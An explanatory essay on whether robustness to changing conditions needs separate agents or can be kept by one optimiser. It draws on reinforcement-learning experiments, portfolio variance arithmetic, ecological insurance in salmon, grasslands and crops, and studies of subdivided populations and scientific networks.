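# Can one optimiser stay robust in a changing environment, or does robustness need separate agents?

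## What brittleness, diversity and separate agents mean

A system is robust if it keeps doing its job when conditions change, or recovers soon afterwards. Ecologists study robustness in forests and microbes, economists in portfolios, and computer scientists in software and in programs that learn. Researchers in all these fields have found that a system tuned closely to one set of conditions often fails when those conditions shift, and that having alternatives available helps it cope. They disagree about whether one learner can carry all the alternatives itself, or whether the alternatives last only if separate agents carry them.

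An experiment with a simulated robot shows the failure. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a program to push a puck to a goal using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Standard training produced a program that sent the puck along the same route every time, which was all the task required. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way after training, the program almost always pushed the puck into it.

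Another program, trained on the same unobstructed task but with an extra reward for varying its actions, had learned many routes to the goal, and some still worked when the way was blocked. The standard reward did not encourage learning more than one route, because variety adds nothing to the score until the environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine note that when a program can observe its whole situation, some rule that always takes the same action in the same situation will earn the highest possible reward.

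An optimiser is a process that changes itself or its choices to raise one score. Examples are a training algorithm and a plant breeder who selects only for yield. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In the puck experiment, the training algorithm is the optimiser and the trained program is the policy. The distinction matters because one optimiser can produce a hundred policies.

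Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change the system wasn't tuned for. The word fits best when a better-prepared system would have coped. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, put obstacles in front of simulated walking robots, pushed their joints and cut their motors. At the largest disturbances, every training method they compared failed most of the tests. Those failures are poor evidence of brittleness if no system could have avoided them.

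For robustness, diversity means differences between alternatives that still matter after conditions change. The number of policies does not measure this. In a simple navigation task, Kumar and colleagues had a standard algorithm learn six nominally different policies, but nearly all of their paths ran straight to the goal, so a single wall would have blocked them.

A small change in conditions can cause a very large drop in performance. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained only on shortest routes gave valid directions on 99% of new trips. The researchers then occasionally replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, as a detour would. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid rides fell to 69%, and with a 10%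 chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged roughly forty turns, so a 1% chance would affect about one ride in three, which suggests that most rides with even one detour went wrong.

A network trained on random routes through the same streets did far better. It gave valid directions on nearly every ride at the 10% setting, and on 74% of rides when the researchers overrode three turns in four. That network was also larger and was trained on 91 million routes rather than 2.9 million, so the random routes may not explain the whole difference. But size alone can't explain it either, because a network just as large, trained on 31 million slightly perturbed shortest routes, dropped to 52% at the 1% setting and 3% at the 10% setting.

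Vafa and colleagues took the failures as evidence that the networks held an incoherent map of the city. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) disputes this for the network trained on random wanderings, reporting that the network's internal activity contained a highly faithful map. The network went wrong because it lost track of its position on the map, and strengthening its internal signal for the true position removed much of the error. So brittleness describes how a system performs, and a brittle system may still contain the knowledge it needed.

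### Resisting a change and recovering from it

*Integrating Ecological and Engineering Concepts of Resilience in Microbial Communities* (Song, Renslow and colleagues, 2015) uses robustness as the general term for resistance, the ability to maintain a function against a disturbance, and resilience, the ability to recover the function afterwards. The taxi network has some of both. Beckmann and colleagues found that when it mistakes one intersection for another, the wrong intersection usually permits the same turns as the right one, so the next move stays legal. The network then uses its record of recent positions to recover its correct location.

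A system that resists disturbance well may not recover well, and vice versa. In the forest study *Quantifying resilience of multiple ecosystem services and biodiversity in a temperate forest*, resistance and recovery were negatively correlated in most scenarios that combined a sudden disturbance with a lasting one. Researchers often study only one of the two. The review *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research* found that a fifth of the papers addressed both.

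Recovery also requires that something survive the failure. Kumar and colleagues gave their robots five trial runs in the changed environment before scoring them. That is a fair test for a robot that can fall over and get up, but it would not work for a bank or a species that does not survive the first trial.

A system can recover a function without restoring the parts that used to perform it. Song and colleagues argue that microbial communities tend to recover functions such as nutrient uptake while their mix of species changes. A group can therefore be robust even when many of its members are not. The recovery helps whoever depends on the nutrient, even if some of the original species have died out.

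### Four kinds of change

A system that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. Kumar and colleagues compared an ordinary policy with one trained against an adversary that disturbed it. The adversarially trained policy performed better than the ordinary one when forces hit the robot's joints or its motors failed, but worse when an obstacle stood in the way. The kind of reserve worth keeping depends on what a system can know about a change beforehand, which varies from one change to another.

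Random swings vary around a steady average, like wet and dry years on a farm. Nobody can tell which comes next, but the range is familiar. Farmers can protect themselves with a mix of fields or crops that do not all do badly together, or simply with savings, since the bad year will end.

When conditions recur, a system has to keep alternatives through the periods when they are useless. A city with snowy winters knows it will need its snowplough again, but a manager who judged each asset by this quarter's use would sell it in summer. Recurring conditions also make recovery harder to define, because there is no fixed earlier state to return to. Song and colleagues suggest asking whether a community responds in the same way each time the same conditions return.

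Nobody can store the right answer for conditions never met before. Two things are useful then, a variety of solutions collected before anyone knows what they will be for and the ability to keep learning after the change. The barrier in the puck experiment was only mildly new, because ways around it already existed. A harsher change could make every learned route useless at once, and then only new learning would help.

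An opponent that adapts chooses the change that does the most damage. The taxi experiments by Vafa and colleagues give a rough idea of how much that choice matters. When random legal turns replaced three in four of the choices made by the network trained on random walks, 74% of rides stayed valid. When the replacements were the legal turns the network ranked lowest, at the same rate, only 51% of rides stayed valid. A real opponent can do more damage because it watches the response and attacks again, so it can work through any fixed list of alternatives. Against such an opponent, a system needs some unpredictability and a supply of new responses. It also needs to avoid a weakness shared by all its copies, since one successful attack would then work on all of them.

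Reserves have drawbacks even before they are needed. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) showed in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that rewarding varied behaviour can steer training towards poor solutions on control tasks that demand precise actions, where plainer methods succeed. Whether a reserve is worthwhile depends on how often the relevant change occurs and how severe it is, and we can only guess at both for novel conditions.

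### What can be separate about separate agents

Separate agents are decision-makers that do not share all of their parameters, data, objective and fate. They may still share some of these, and much of the disagreement about whether robustness needs separate agents comes from people picturing different degrees of separation.

Parameters are the numbers inside a trained network that determine its behaviour. If two agents have separate parameters, an update that erases a skill from one leaves it intact in the other. The two can still learn to fail on the same inputs if they train on the same data. Training them on separate data makes this less likely.

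An agent with its own objective can keep working on something that others have dropped as unprofitable. This matters most when old conditions return or new ones appear, because the value of an alternative under those conditions does not show up in the current score.

Agents that exchange solutions spread flawed ones as quickly as good ones. Communication helps a group recover from a change, but it can also leave every member doing the same thing by the time the next change arrives.

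Separate survival means that the ruin of one agent does not ruin the others. Two divisions of a firm may have their own managers, data and targets, and still both close if the firm goes bankrupt.

Diverse behaviour and separate agents can each exist without the other. The policies that Kumar and colleagues trained for variety all sit in a single network, and an extra input selects which one is active. They behave differently, but they share parameters and a reward, and they are kept or discarded together. Two rival banks that license the same fraud-detection model have different owners, goals and balance sheets, but they are effectively one decision-maker when it comes to which payments to block. A fraudster who gets past the model at one bank has a good chance of getting past it at the other.

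The number of agents can also depend on the level at which we count them. Suppose a company trains a league of a hundred game-playing policies, each with its own parameters, which play against one another and adapt to one another. Each match has two agents with opposed objectives, and the league has a hundred. But the company decides which policies play each other, which to keep and what counts as winning, and it runs every match in the same simulator. At the company level, the league is one optimiser with a hundred parts, and if the simulator misrepresents the world, all hundred policies will have learned from the same misrepresentation.

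Neither count is wrong. Song and colleagues point out that microbial communities rarely have an obvious physical boundary, so the observer has to state where the system ends and which function is under study. The same applies to leagues, firms and markets. Anyone who claims that robustness needs separate agents has to specify the level at which they are separate and what they do not share.

### Why correlation sets a floor

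Portfolio theory gives exact arithmetic for one part of the argument. Suppose there are n equally weighted units, such as fields, shares or models, and the output of each has variance s² (the average squared distance from its mean). The correlation between any two outputs is r, where 0 means their swings are unrelated and 1 means they move in step.

The variance of the sum of the outputs contains n terms of size s², one for each unit, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². That leaves

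variance of the average = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

With ten uncorrelated units (n = 10, r = 0), the variance is 0.10s², a tenth of a single unit's variance. If the ten have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is s²(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.55s². With a hundred units at the same correlation, it is s²(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or 0.505s², so the ninety extra units reduce the variance by only 0.045s².

As n grows, the 1/n term vanishes and the variance approaches rs², a floor that adding more units cannot lower. At a correlation of 0.5 the floor is 0.5s², the same variance as two uncorrelated units. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding units. Ten units with r = 0.1 have a variance of 0.19s², compared with 0.505s² for a hundred units with r = 0.5.

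The formula treats r as known and fixed, but a shock that hits every unit at once can raise the correlation just when the spread is most needed. The formula also describes only random swings in an average, which is not always the quantity of interest. Where one surviving unit is enough to carry on, the relevant quantity is the probability that all of them fail together.

### Three views

The first view is that robustness needs separate agents, because an optimiser with one score will eventually discard whatever does not raise that score. Separate agents would preserve alternatives, because each has its own objectives and survives independently of the others.

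The second view is that one learner can maintain the alternatives itself if its score rewards keeping them or its training is varied enough.

The third view is that robustness depends on whether a system's alternatives fail independently, not on whether they are in one learner or many.

These groups would disagree about the company's league. People who want separate agents would object that all hundred policies depend on one company and one simulator. Those who trust a single learner could accept the league as one optimiser maintaining its own alternatives, though they might doubt that it needs a hundred sets of parameters. Anyone concerned only with independence can't draw a conclusion from the league's size until someone has measured how often its policies fail on the same problems.

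## The ecological case for separate populations

Much of the evidence that robustness needs separate agents comes from ecologists, who have long-term records of living populations and can check how often neighbouring ones do badly in the same year. In its strongest form, their argument is that living systems survive change because different populations respond to it differently.

The argument starts from the trade-offs within a single organism. A plant that puts its growth into deep roots has less left for leaves, so it does well in dry years but competes poorly with its neighbours in wet ones. Natural selection within a population favours whatever compromise works locally, and does not reward traits for being useful in another place or decade. Similarly, the standard training in the puck experiment did not reward spare routes.

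A second population living under different conditions avoids this problem because it uses the alternative traits all the time. Salmon in a cold creek keep their cold-water traits because salmon without them die there, not because the species might need them later. Selection therefore keeps the traits working, with little burden on the rest of the species. If the first population collapses, the second is still alive and can spread into the vacant water. A single population would have to keep the same traits while selection worked against them.

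### How the insurance works

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, formalised the insurance hypothesis, which holds that when an ecosystem has many species, some are more likely to keep functioning when others fail. In their model, having more species makes total productivity vary less over time (the buffering effect) and raises its average (the performance-enhancing effect).

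A meadow with two grasses shows how these differ. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. Grown alone, the first grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and the second does the reverse, so each averages 6 tonnes. If each always covers half the meadow, the yield is 5 + 1 = 6 tonnes every year. This is pure buffering, because the mixture removes the variation without changing the average.

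If the grass that suits the year spreads into ground the other can't use, the average rises above 6 tonnes. The average would reach 10 if the favoured grass could take over the whole meadow each year. This second effect also requires growth to shift quickly and the losing grass to survive in small numbers until a year that suits it.

Each extra species raises the average yield by less than the one before. Suppose each species' yield in a given year is an independent random number between 0 and 10 tonnes, and the best species takes over. The expected yield with n species is then 10n/(n + 1), or 5 tonnes with one species, 6.7 with two, 8 with four and 9 with nine. The average also levels off in Yachi and Loreau's model, and does so with fewer species when their responses vary more.

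Loreau (2010) shows in *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* that having several species that can do the same job provides no insurance if they respond to change in perfect synchrony. *The illusion of functional stability*, a study of microbes in a connected series of natural and engineered waters, therefore distinguishes redundancy from insurance. A task has redundancy if many microbes carry the genes for it, but it is insured only if those microbes react differently when conditions change.

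### Populations that do badly in different years

The best-known measurement comes from Bristol Bay in Alaska, where sockeye salmon hatch in rivers and lakes, feed at sea and return to spawn. Each population has adapted to its own stretch of water. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reported detectable genetic differences between sockeye in streams less than a mile apart.

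Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, analysed more than fifty years of returns to these rivers. The total return would have been about 2.2 times as variable with one homogeneous population. According to SeafoodSource's *Population diversity vital to salmon fisheries*, the researchers estimated that without this diversity the fishery would close once every two or three years, instead of once every 25. Closures would increase much more than variability because a fishery closes only in very poor years, and greater variability makes those years disproportionately common.

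If the figure of 2.2 compares standard deviations relative to the mean, the variance is about 4.8 (2.2²) times smaller. By the variance formula, about five equally sized, uncorrelated populations would produce that reduction. Bristol Bay has many more than five, so its populations must differ greatly in size, or share some of their good and bad years, or both. *Assessing spatial covariance among time series of abundance* notes that neighbouring populations tend to rise and fall together under large-scale influences, a pattern ecologists call the Moran effect.

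The homogeneous Bristol Bay population is a calculation, because nobody has merged the real populations. The chinook salmon of California's Sacramento River offer a rough real-world comparison. InvestigateWest reported that hatcheries, dams and other changes had reduced their genetic diversity, and that the young fish now all leave for the sea within a short period, whereas young Bristol Bay sockeye leave over several months. If food at sea is scarce during that short period, almost a whole generation goes hungry. But dams also harm salmon in other ways, so lost diversity can't explain all of the river's troubles.

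A smaller study shows that the gain in stability depends heavily on which populations are combined. *Population dynamics of Pinfish in the eastern Gulf of Mexico (1998-2016)* compared populations of a small coastal fish in four Florida estuaries. The four together were 42% more stable than a single homogeneous population. The two northern estuaries alone were 35% more stable, close to the roughly 41% expected from two equally variable, unrelated populations, so they behaved almost independently. The two southern estuaries are just as separate on a map, but together they were only 5% more stable, so they behaved almost like a single population.

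### A steadier meadow made of less steady species

We can't isolate the effect of diversity from records of wild fish, because the populations differ in many other ways. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) controlled diversity directly in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*. In a seven-hectare field at Cedar Creek, Minnesota, they laid out 168 plots, each nine metres square, and randomly assigned each plot to receive 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species, drawn at random from a pool of 18. They weeded the plots three or four times a year, and every August they clipped, dried and weighed strips of the vegetation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the ten years of measurement.

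Stability here means a plot's average biomass divided by the standard deviation of that biomass over time. On average, the plots with the most species were about 70% more stable than plots with one species, but individual species were less stable the more species they shared a plot with.

One relationship in the data helps to explain both results. The variance of a species' biomass rose roughly as its average biomass, m, raised to the power 1.6:

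variance = c × m^1.6.

Taking the square root and dividing by m gives the size of the swings relative to the average, √c × m^(−0.2). This grows as m shrinks, so a scarce species fluctuates more, relative to its average, than an abundant one. Suppose sixteen species share equally the biomass that one species would have had alone. With a sixteenth of the biomass, each has relative swings 16^0.2, or 1.74, times as wide. If the sixteen fluctuate independently, the relative swings of their total are smaller by a factor of √16, or 4. They are therefore 1.74/4, or 0.44, times as wide as those of the single-species plot, which makes the mixed plot about 2.3 times as stable. The real plots were about 1.7 times as stable. A shortfall is expected when a few species dominate and all the species get the same weather.

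Averaging and higher biomass both contributed to stability. In the last five years, plots with 16 species held 180% more biomass than single-species plots, an effect called overyielding. Stability here is the average divided by the size of the swings, so a higher average raises it even if the swings stay the same. Either a higher average or smaller swings would help a farmer who needs a minimum amount of fodder every year, but a higher average alone does not make the harvest vary less.

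Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) had already warned against reading too much biology into results like these in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*. They argued that averaging alone will essentially always make a total steadier as species are added, even if the species barely affect one another. When they fitted a simple simulation to Tilman's grassland, they found that averaging might explain a substantial part of its stability.

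The Cedar Creek results partly support them. Tilman and colleagues found two causes, one of which was averaging. They also looked for a third, in which competing species increasingly offset each other, one expanding as another declines. They found no evidence of it, because the total covariance between species did not fall as the number of species rose. Insurance does not require such compensation, since the total is steadier if species simply don't rise and fall together.

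Averaging benefits anyone who lives off the total, so diversity is just as useful despite the objection. But the objection weakens the inference from meadows to separate agents, because averaging doesn't require living, competing populations. Separate species help here because they fluctuate differently, as people who hold the third view would expect.

The benefit also depends on the kind of change. In an earlier experiment that Tilman and colleagues discuss, researchers imposed an eight-week drought on plots of differing diversity, and the plots lost the same proportion of their biomass however many species they had. At Cedar Creek, diversity had a stronger effect in the second five years than in the first. Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022) report the same tendency elsewhere in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*. Herion, Andrzejak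 and colleagues (2026), in *Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management*, found that a more variable climate makes even species-rich grasslands less steady.

### Diseases that follow the commonest crop

A crop disease becomes more likely when farmers all plant a crop it can infect, whereas planting a thirsty crop does not make drought more likely. Monoculture is therefore more dangerous than calculations based only on random swings suggest.

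In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States. Most American corn carried an inherited trait called Texas cytoplasm, which let seed companies produce hybrid seed without paying workers to remove the plants' tassels by hand. The trait also made plants highly sensitive to a toxin produced by a new race of the fungus. Farmers were growing many different hybrids from competing companies, but most of those hybrids shared this vulnerability.

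The Irish potato famine began in 1845, when the water mould *Phytophthora infestans* reached Ireland. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so each plant is a genetic copy of its parent, and many of the rural poor depended on a single variety, the Lumper. Hundreds of thousands of households worked their own plots, yet most grew nearly the same plant. About a million people died. Uniform potatoes were only part of the cause. The same disease ruined potato crops across northern Europe, but fewer people there relied on potatoes for most of their food, and poverty and British policy made the Irish losses far deadlier. More kinds of potato might not have helped much if the mould could infect them all, but other crops would have helped.

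A mixture of plant varieties can stop an epidemic that would spread through a uniform field. Suppose one infected plant infects five others when every plant around it is susceptible. Each of those infects five more, and the disease takes over the field. If only one plant in ten is susceptible and the spores land at random, each infected plant infects half a plant on average, and the outbreak dies out. The mixture therefore reduces the total loss as well as spreading it over several varieties, and even the susceptible plants benefit.

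Evolution makes uniformity more dangerous. A fungus gains much more from a mutation that lets it infect the most common variety than from one that lets it infect a rare variety, because it can spread to many more fields. When the threat is a pathogen, the correlation r in the variance formula therefore depends partly on what farmers plant, since planting more of the same variety raises the chance that all the fields fail together.

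Mixing varieties can help protect rice from blast, a fungal disease that can cut yields by up to 30%. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports on farmers in Yunnan, China, who interplanted susceptible rice with resistant varieties. The susceptible plants suffered much less blast and yielded more than susceptible plants grown alone.

*Morphological Characterization and Genetic Diversity of Rice Blast Fungus, Pyricularia oryzae* notes, however, that resistant varieties usually lose their resistance within a few years of release because the fungus adapts. California had only one blast-resistant commercial variety, M-208. *Genetic Structure of the Rice Blast Pathogen (Magnaporthe oryzae) over a Decade* found that California samples of the fungus from the 1990s all belonged to one genetic type, while samples from the following decade included 14 more. The type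 that most often infected M-208 was absent from the earlier samples. The researchers suspect that it had recently arrived from elsewhere, so the fungus may not have adapted within California, but growers could still no longer rely on their single source of resistance.

*Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how breeders converted the prized Japanese rice variety Koshihikari into a multiline, a mixture of plants that are nearly identical except in their resistance to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers in Niigata Prefecture planted it on 94,000 hectares in 2005. The programme monitors which races of the fungus are spreading and adjusts the seed mixture to match. If the mixture were fixed, the fungus could in time evolve to infect every component.

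Niigata's rice fields vary in blast resistance but are nearly uniform otherwise, and the rice cooks and tastes the same from one field to the next. This suggests that a system can get much of the protection of diversity without varying everything, provided someone knows which trait the next attack will exploit. Breeders know this for blast, but in 1970 the seed companies had no comparable plan for a trait they valued for its convenience.

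### Large webs can be unstable

The cases so far treat extra species as harmless at worst. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), the theorist Robert May gave a reason to think they could do damage. He imagined n species at equilibrium, each of which would return to its normal numbers after a small disturbance if left alone. Any two species interact with probability C, and the strengths of the interactions are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When n is large, the whole web almost certainly returns to equilibrium if

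σ√(nC) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species, a one-in-ten chance of interaction and σ = 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the web is stable. Raise the number of species to 120 and it becomes 0.3 × √12, or 1.04. Twenty additional species have made the web unstable, because each one brings interactions that can pass a disturbance on and amplify it.

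Loreau replies that May's mathematics is about whether every population returns to its equilibrium in a constant environment, whereas the insurance hypothesis is about the total output of an ecosystem in a changing one. That total can be steady while the populations fluctuate a good deal, as in the Cedar Creek plots, where individual species were less stable but the totals were more stable.

Real food webs are also not random. Peter Yodzis built models from recorded feeding relationships and plausible interaction strengths, and these models were generally more stable than randomly assembled webs. In May's formula, the product nC is roughly the number of other species that each species interacts with. The formula suggests that a large web could remain stable if that number stays fixed as the web grows, because adding species would then not push it towards instability.

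The objection still partly holds, because Loreau accepts that diversity stabilises a total only if interactions among many species do not strongly destabilise their populations. Separate populations that depend heavily on one another can spread disturbances as well as absorb them, so the effect of having more populations depends on how tightly they are connected.

### Who held the diversity

The fish, grassland and rice systems did better when their parts responded differently to the same conditions. These cases are much less clear on who has to control those parts.

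Nobody designed the mixture of salmon populations in Bristol Bay. Salmon return to spawn in the waters where they hatched, and the differences between streams maintain the differences between populations. This is close to what advocates of separate agents have in mind. At Cedar Creek, by contrast, one research team chose the species for every plot and weeded out any others, and in Niigata one programme manages the seed mixture. A central planner can therefore supply diversity and even update it as an opponent adapts.

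Having many decision-makers does not guarantee robustness. American corn growers and seed companies in 1970 had separate owners and finances, and Irish households worked their own plots. But each had reasons to choose what the others chose, so in both cases the crops shared a weakness.

In all the successful cases, separate organisms carried the responses. A rice plant cannot change its resistance genes halfway through the season, so a prefecture that wants two kinds of resistance has to plant two kinds of rice. This limit is not absolute even in biology, because some organisms tolerate a wide range of conditions. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* found that communities of generalist bacteria were more productive and steadier than communities of specialists. Each member of a community can therefore have some of the breadth that the community needs.

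Complete separation isn't ideal either. In *Biodiversity as spatial insurance in heterogeneous landscapes*, Loreau, Mouquet and Gonzalez (2003) modelled several local communities linked by the movement of organisms. This movement provides the insurance because it lets species suited to new conditions arrive from other communities. But when organisms move too freely, an intermediate type comes to dominate everywhere, and no community retains the specialised alternatives.

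The ecological evidence doesn't settle whether a learning system is more like the rice plant, whose survival depends on the responses it already has, or the programme that chooses the seed, which can keep several varieties and change the mixture. The programme has that flexibility only while it maintains varieties that this year's fungus has made useless.

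## The case for searching separately

Separate populations can preserve existing alternatives, as the salmon streams do, and may also help a group find better ones. The argument is that searchers who share everything settle too early on the first good answer, while partly isolated searchers keep working on options that the others have rejected.

Suppose a hundred hikers in thick fog want to reach the highest ground. They can feel only the slope underfoot, so each walks uphill. An 80-metre hill is near the start, and a 100-metre hill is farther off, across a valley. If the hikers radio their altitudes and always join whoever is highest, everyone else will follow the first few who climb the near hill. Every step from the top leads down, so the search ends at 80 metres.

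If the hikers split into ten parties without radios, and each party has a one-in-five chance of setting off towards the far hill, the chance that at least one party climbs it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The chance is 20% if everyone stays together. Once the parties compare altitudes, they can all go to the higher hill, but until then most of them are no better off for having split up.

The same arithmetic applies to one hiker who makes ten independent attempts and records the results. It shows that independent attempts are valuable, but not that separate searchers have to make them.

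### Wright's small populations and Fisher's large one

The American geneticist Sewall Wright raised this problem for evolution in the early 1930s. He pictured a landscape in which height represents fitness and natural selection moves a population uphill. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, illustrate the problem with two genes that affect an animal's coat. One combination of the genes has a fitness of 1 and another has 0.8, perhaps because both coats hide the animal but the second comes with lower fertility. The combinations in between make the animal conspicuous and have a fitness of 0.4 or less. A population at 0.8 can't reach 1 by selection alone, because selection removes the animals in between.

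Wright concluded that a species "must not be under strict control of natural selection" if it is to keep evolving. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small local populations. Chance can change which genes are common in a small population, a process called genetic drift. Drift occasionally takes a population down into a valley. If the population crosses it, selection carries the population up the higher peak on the other side. The population then thrives and sends out more migrants, which spread the better combination of genes through the species.

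The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher thought that ordinary selection was enough in a large, freely mixing population, where chance rarely overwhelms even a slight advantage. He also doubted that populations often get stuck. An organism can vary in so many ways that a population that seems to be on a peak can probably still go up in some direction, and a change in the environment can open a new route. But Coyne and colleagues point out that, although any one resting place is less likely to be a true peak as the number of traits grows, the number of resting places may grow so fast that there are more true peaks in total.

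Wright's mathematics shows why he wanted small populations. Let W₁ be the average fitness at the current peak and W₀ the average fitness at the lowest point on the easiest route to the next one. The rate at which a population of N individuals crosses is proportional to

(W₀/W₁)^(2N).

If the crossing lowers fitness by 5%, this factor is 0.95^20, or 0.36, for a population of ten. For a population of a hundred it is 0.95^200, or 0.000035, about ten thousand times smaller. But drift works in both directions, so a small population is also more likely to leave the higher peak after reaching it.

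Coyne and colleagues accepted that populations could sometimes cross valleys in this way, but rejected the theory as an important explanation of adaptation. They found little evidence that real populations lose fitness on their way between peaks. They also doubted that a better combination of genes would spread once one population had found it. Heavy migration swamps the combination before it can establish itself, while light migration may never carry it past local barriers. Interbreeding also separates genes that work only together. In laboratory experiments, selection in divided populations had not produced larger gains than selection in large undivided ones.

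Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that subdivision matters more than this allows. When genes interact, a gene that helps in one local population can do harm in another, and drift in a small population can increase the variation available to selection. *The Ongoing Synthesis* (Goodnight and Wade 2000) answered a further paper by Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000). In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne recalls that the critique persuaded James Crow, a colleague of Wright's, to give up the theory, but Coyne admits that he is biased about its influence.

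The case for separate search can hold without most of Wright's theory. Coyne and colleagues grant that a divided species might adapt faster or reach a higher peak if its populations have settled on different combinations of genes, whether through drift or selection. If some parties of hikers start out towards the far hill, nobody has to cross the valley to reach it.

### Bacteria that started slowly and finished ahead

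Nahum, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *A tortoise–hare pattern seen in adapting structured and unstructured populations*, tested this with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They divided the bacteria into 96 subpopulations, according to the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre. In one treatment, bacteria could migrate only to neighbouring subpopulations, and in the other they could migrate to any subpopulation.

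An earlier account of the experiment, in *Enhancing Evolution* (Nahum, 2013), reports that the bacteria that could migrate anywhere were fitter after 12 transfers, but those with restricted migration had overtaken them by transfer 36. The restricted bacteria had also accumulated more mutations and were more genetically diverse.

The likely explanation is that a helpful mutation spreads quickly through a well-mixed population and eliminates its rivals, including some that would have led to a higher peak. When migration is restricted, the mutation spreads slowly, so its rivals have time to improve. The subpopulations were large, so drift probably had little effect. The ancestral strain carried harmful mutations and was evolving in a stressful environment, which may have left several peaks within reach. The experiment therefore supports Wright's view that partial isolation is valuable, but not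 his account of how populations cross valleys.

Nahum also simulated the process with the NK model, in which an organism is a string of N bits and each bit's contribution to fitness depends on K others. With K = 0 the landscape has a single peak, and well-mixed populations climbed it faster than populations with restricted migration, but both reached the same fitness. With N = 15 and K = 8 the landscape has many peaks, and the populations with restricted migration improved more slowly at first but reached higher fitness. Their final fitness was significantly higher whenever K was greater than 3.

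Programmers use the same idea in evolutionary computation, which solves problems by copying, altering and selecting candidate solutions. In an island model, several groups of candidates, called islands, evolve separately, and a few candidates occasionally move between them. If candidates move too often, the islands behave like one population, but if they move too rarely, a good solution stays on the island where it evolved while the other islands keep improving worse ones. The programmer has to choose a rate without knowing how rugged the landscape is.

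A completely isolated population risks getting stuck on a poor solution. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reported that, in a long-running experiment with separate populations of *E. coli*, one population called Ara+1 had the lowest fitness and improved least between generations 40,000 and 60,000. It appears to be stuck, and no migrants could bring in the better solutions that the other populations had found.

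Restricting migration doesn't always help. Nahum discusses a similar experiment with yeast, in which populations with more migration ended up fitter. The researchers concluded that the yeast's landscape was smooth. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* found that limited migration helped simulated populations escape lower peaks on a landscape based on antibodies, but not on standard NK landscapes.

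Results for undivided populations are just as mixed. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008) found that small populations of bacteria could end up fitter than large ones when their food was complex, but not when it was simple (*Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*). *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight landscapes that biologists had measured. Larger populations generally reached higher peaks, and an intermediate size was clearly best on only two of the landscapes.

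A single searcher can also escape from a low peak if it sometimes accepts a change that lowers fitness. Coyne and colleagues compare Wright's theory to simulated annealing, a method that improves one candidate solution by trying random changes. If a change lowers fitness from W to W′, the program accepts it with probability (W′/W)^(2N), where N is a setting rather than a number of animals. The probability of accepting a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is one half when 2N = 1 and about one in a thousand when 2N = 10. The program starts with a low N, so that it searches widely, and gradually raises it. If N rises slowly enough, the search is certain to reach the highest peak, but it may take far too long to be useful.

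### Scientists who know less about one another

Scientists can also settle too early because their early results may be misleading, a problem the hikers don't have because they know their altitude. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists who choose between two methods, one slightly more successful than the other. In each round, they use the method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If they all come to think the better method is worse, nobody uses it, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

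Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but that such a community also takes longer to reach the right conclusion.

A simplified case with three clinics shows both effects. Suppose the usual treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%. Each clinic gives the new treatment to ten patients and will abandon it if fewer than half recover. If the clinics pool their results, they will all abandon the better treatment by bad luck about 10% of the time. If they decide separately, each has a 17% chance of abandoning it, but all three do so only about 0.5% of the time. However, in 42% of cases at least one clinic goes back to the worse treatment, and fewer of its patients recover until the clinics share their results. Alternatively, the clinics could pool their results and agree to keep giving a few patients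 the treatment that appears worse.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, identified two ways of keeping a rejected option under consideration for long enough: limiting the information that scientists receive, and giving them initial beliefs so extreme that early results don't move them far. But a community with both never settles on an answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that fewer connections helped only in a narrow range of hard problems, with few scientists, small samples and little difference between the two methods. If each clinic tests the new treatment on a hundred patients instead of ten, pooled results mislead all the clinics less than one time in a thousand, so separating them would prevent almost no errors. A real community rarely knows whether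 its problem falls in the narrow range. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against reducing communication, although they accept the broader finding that a temporary variety of approaches improves inquiry.

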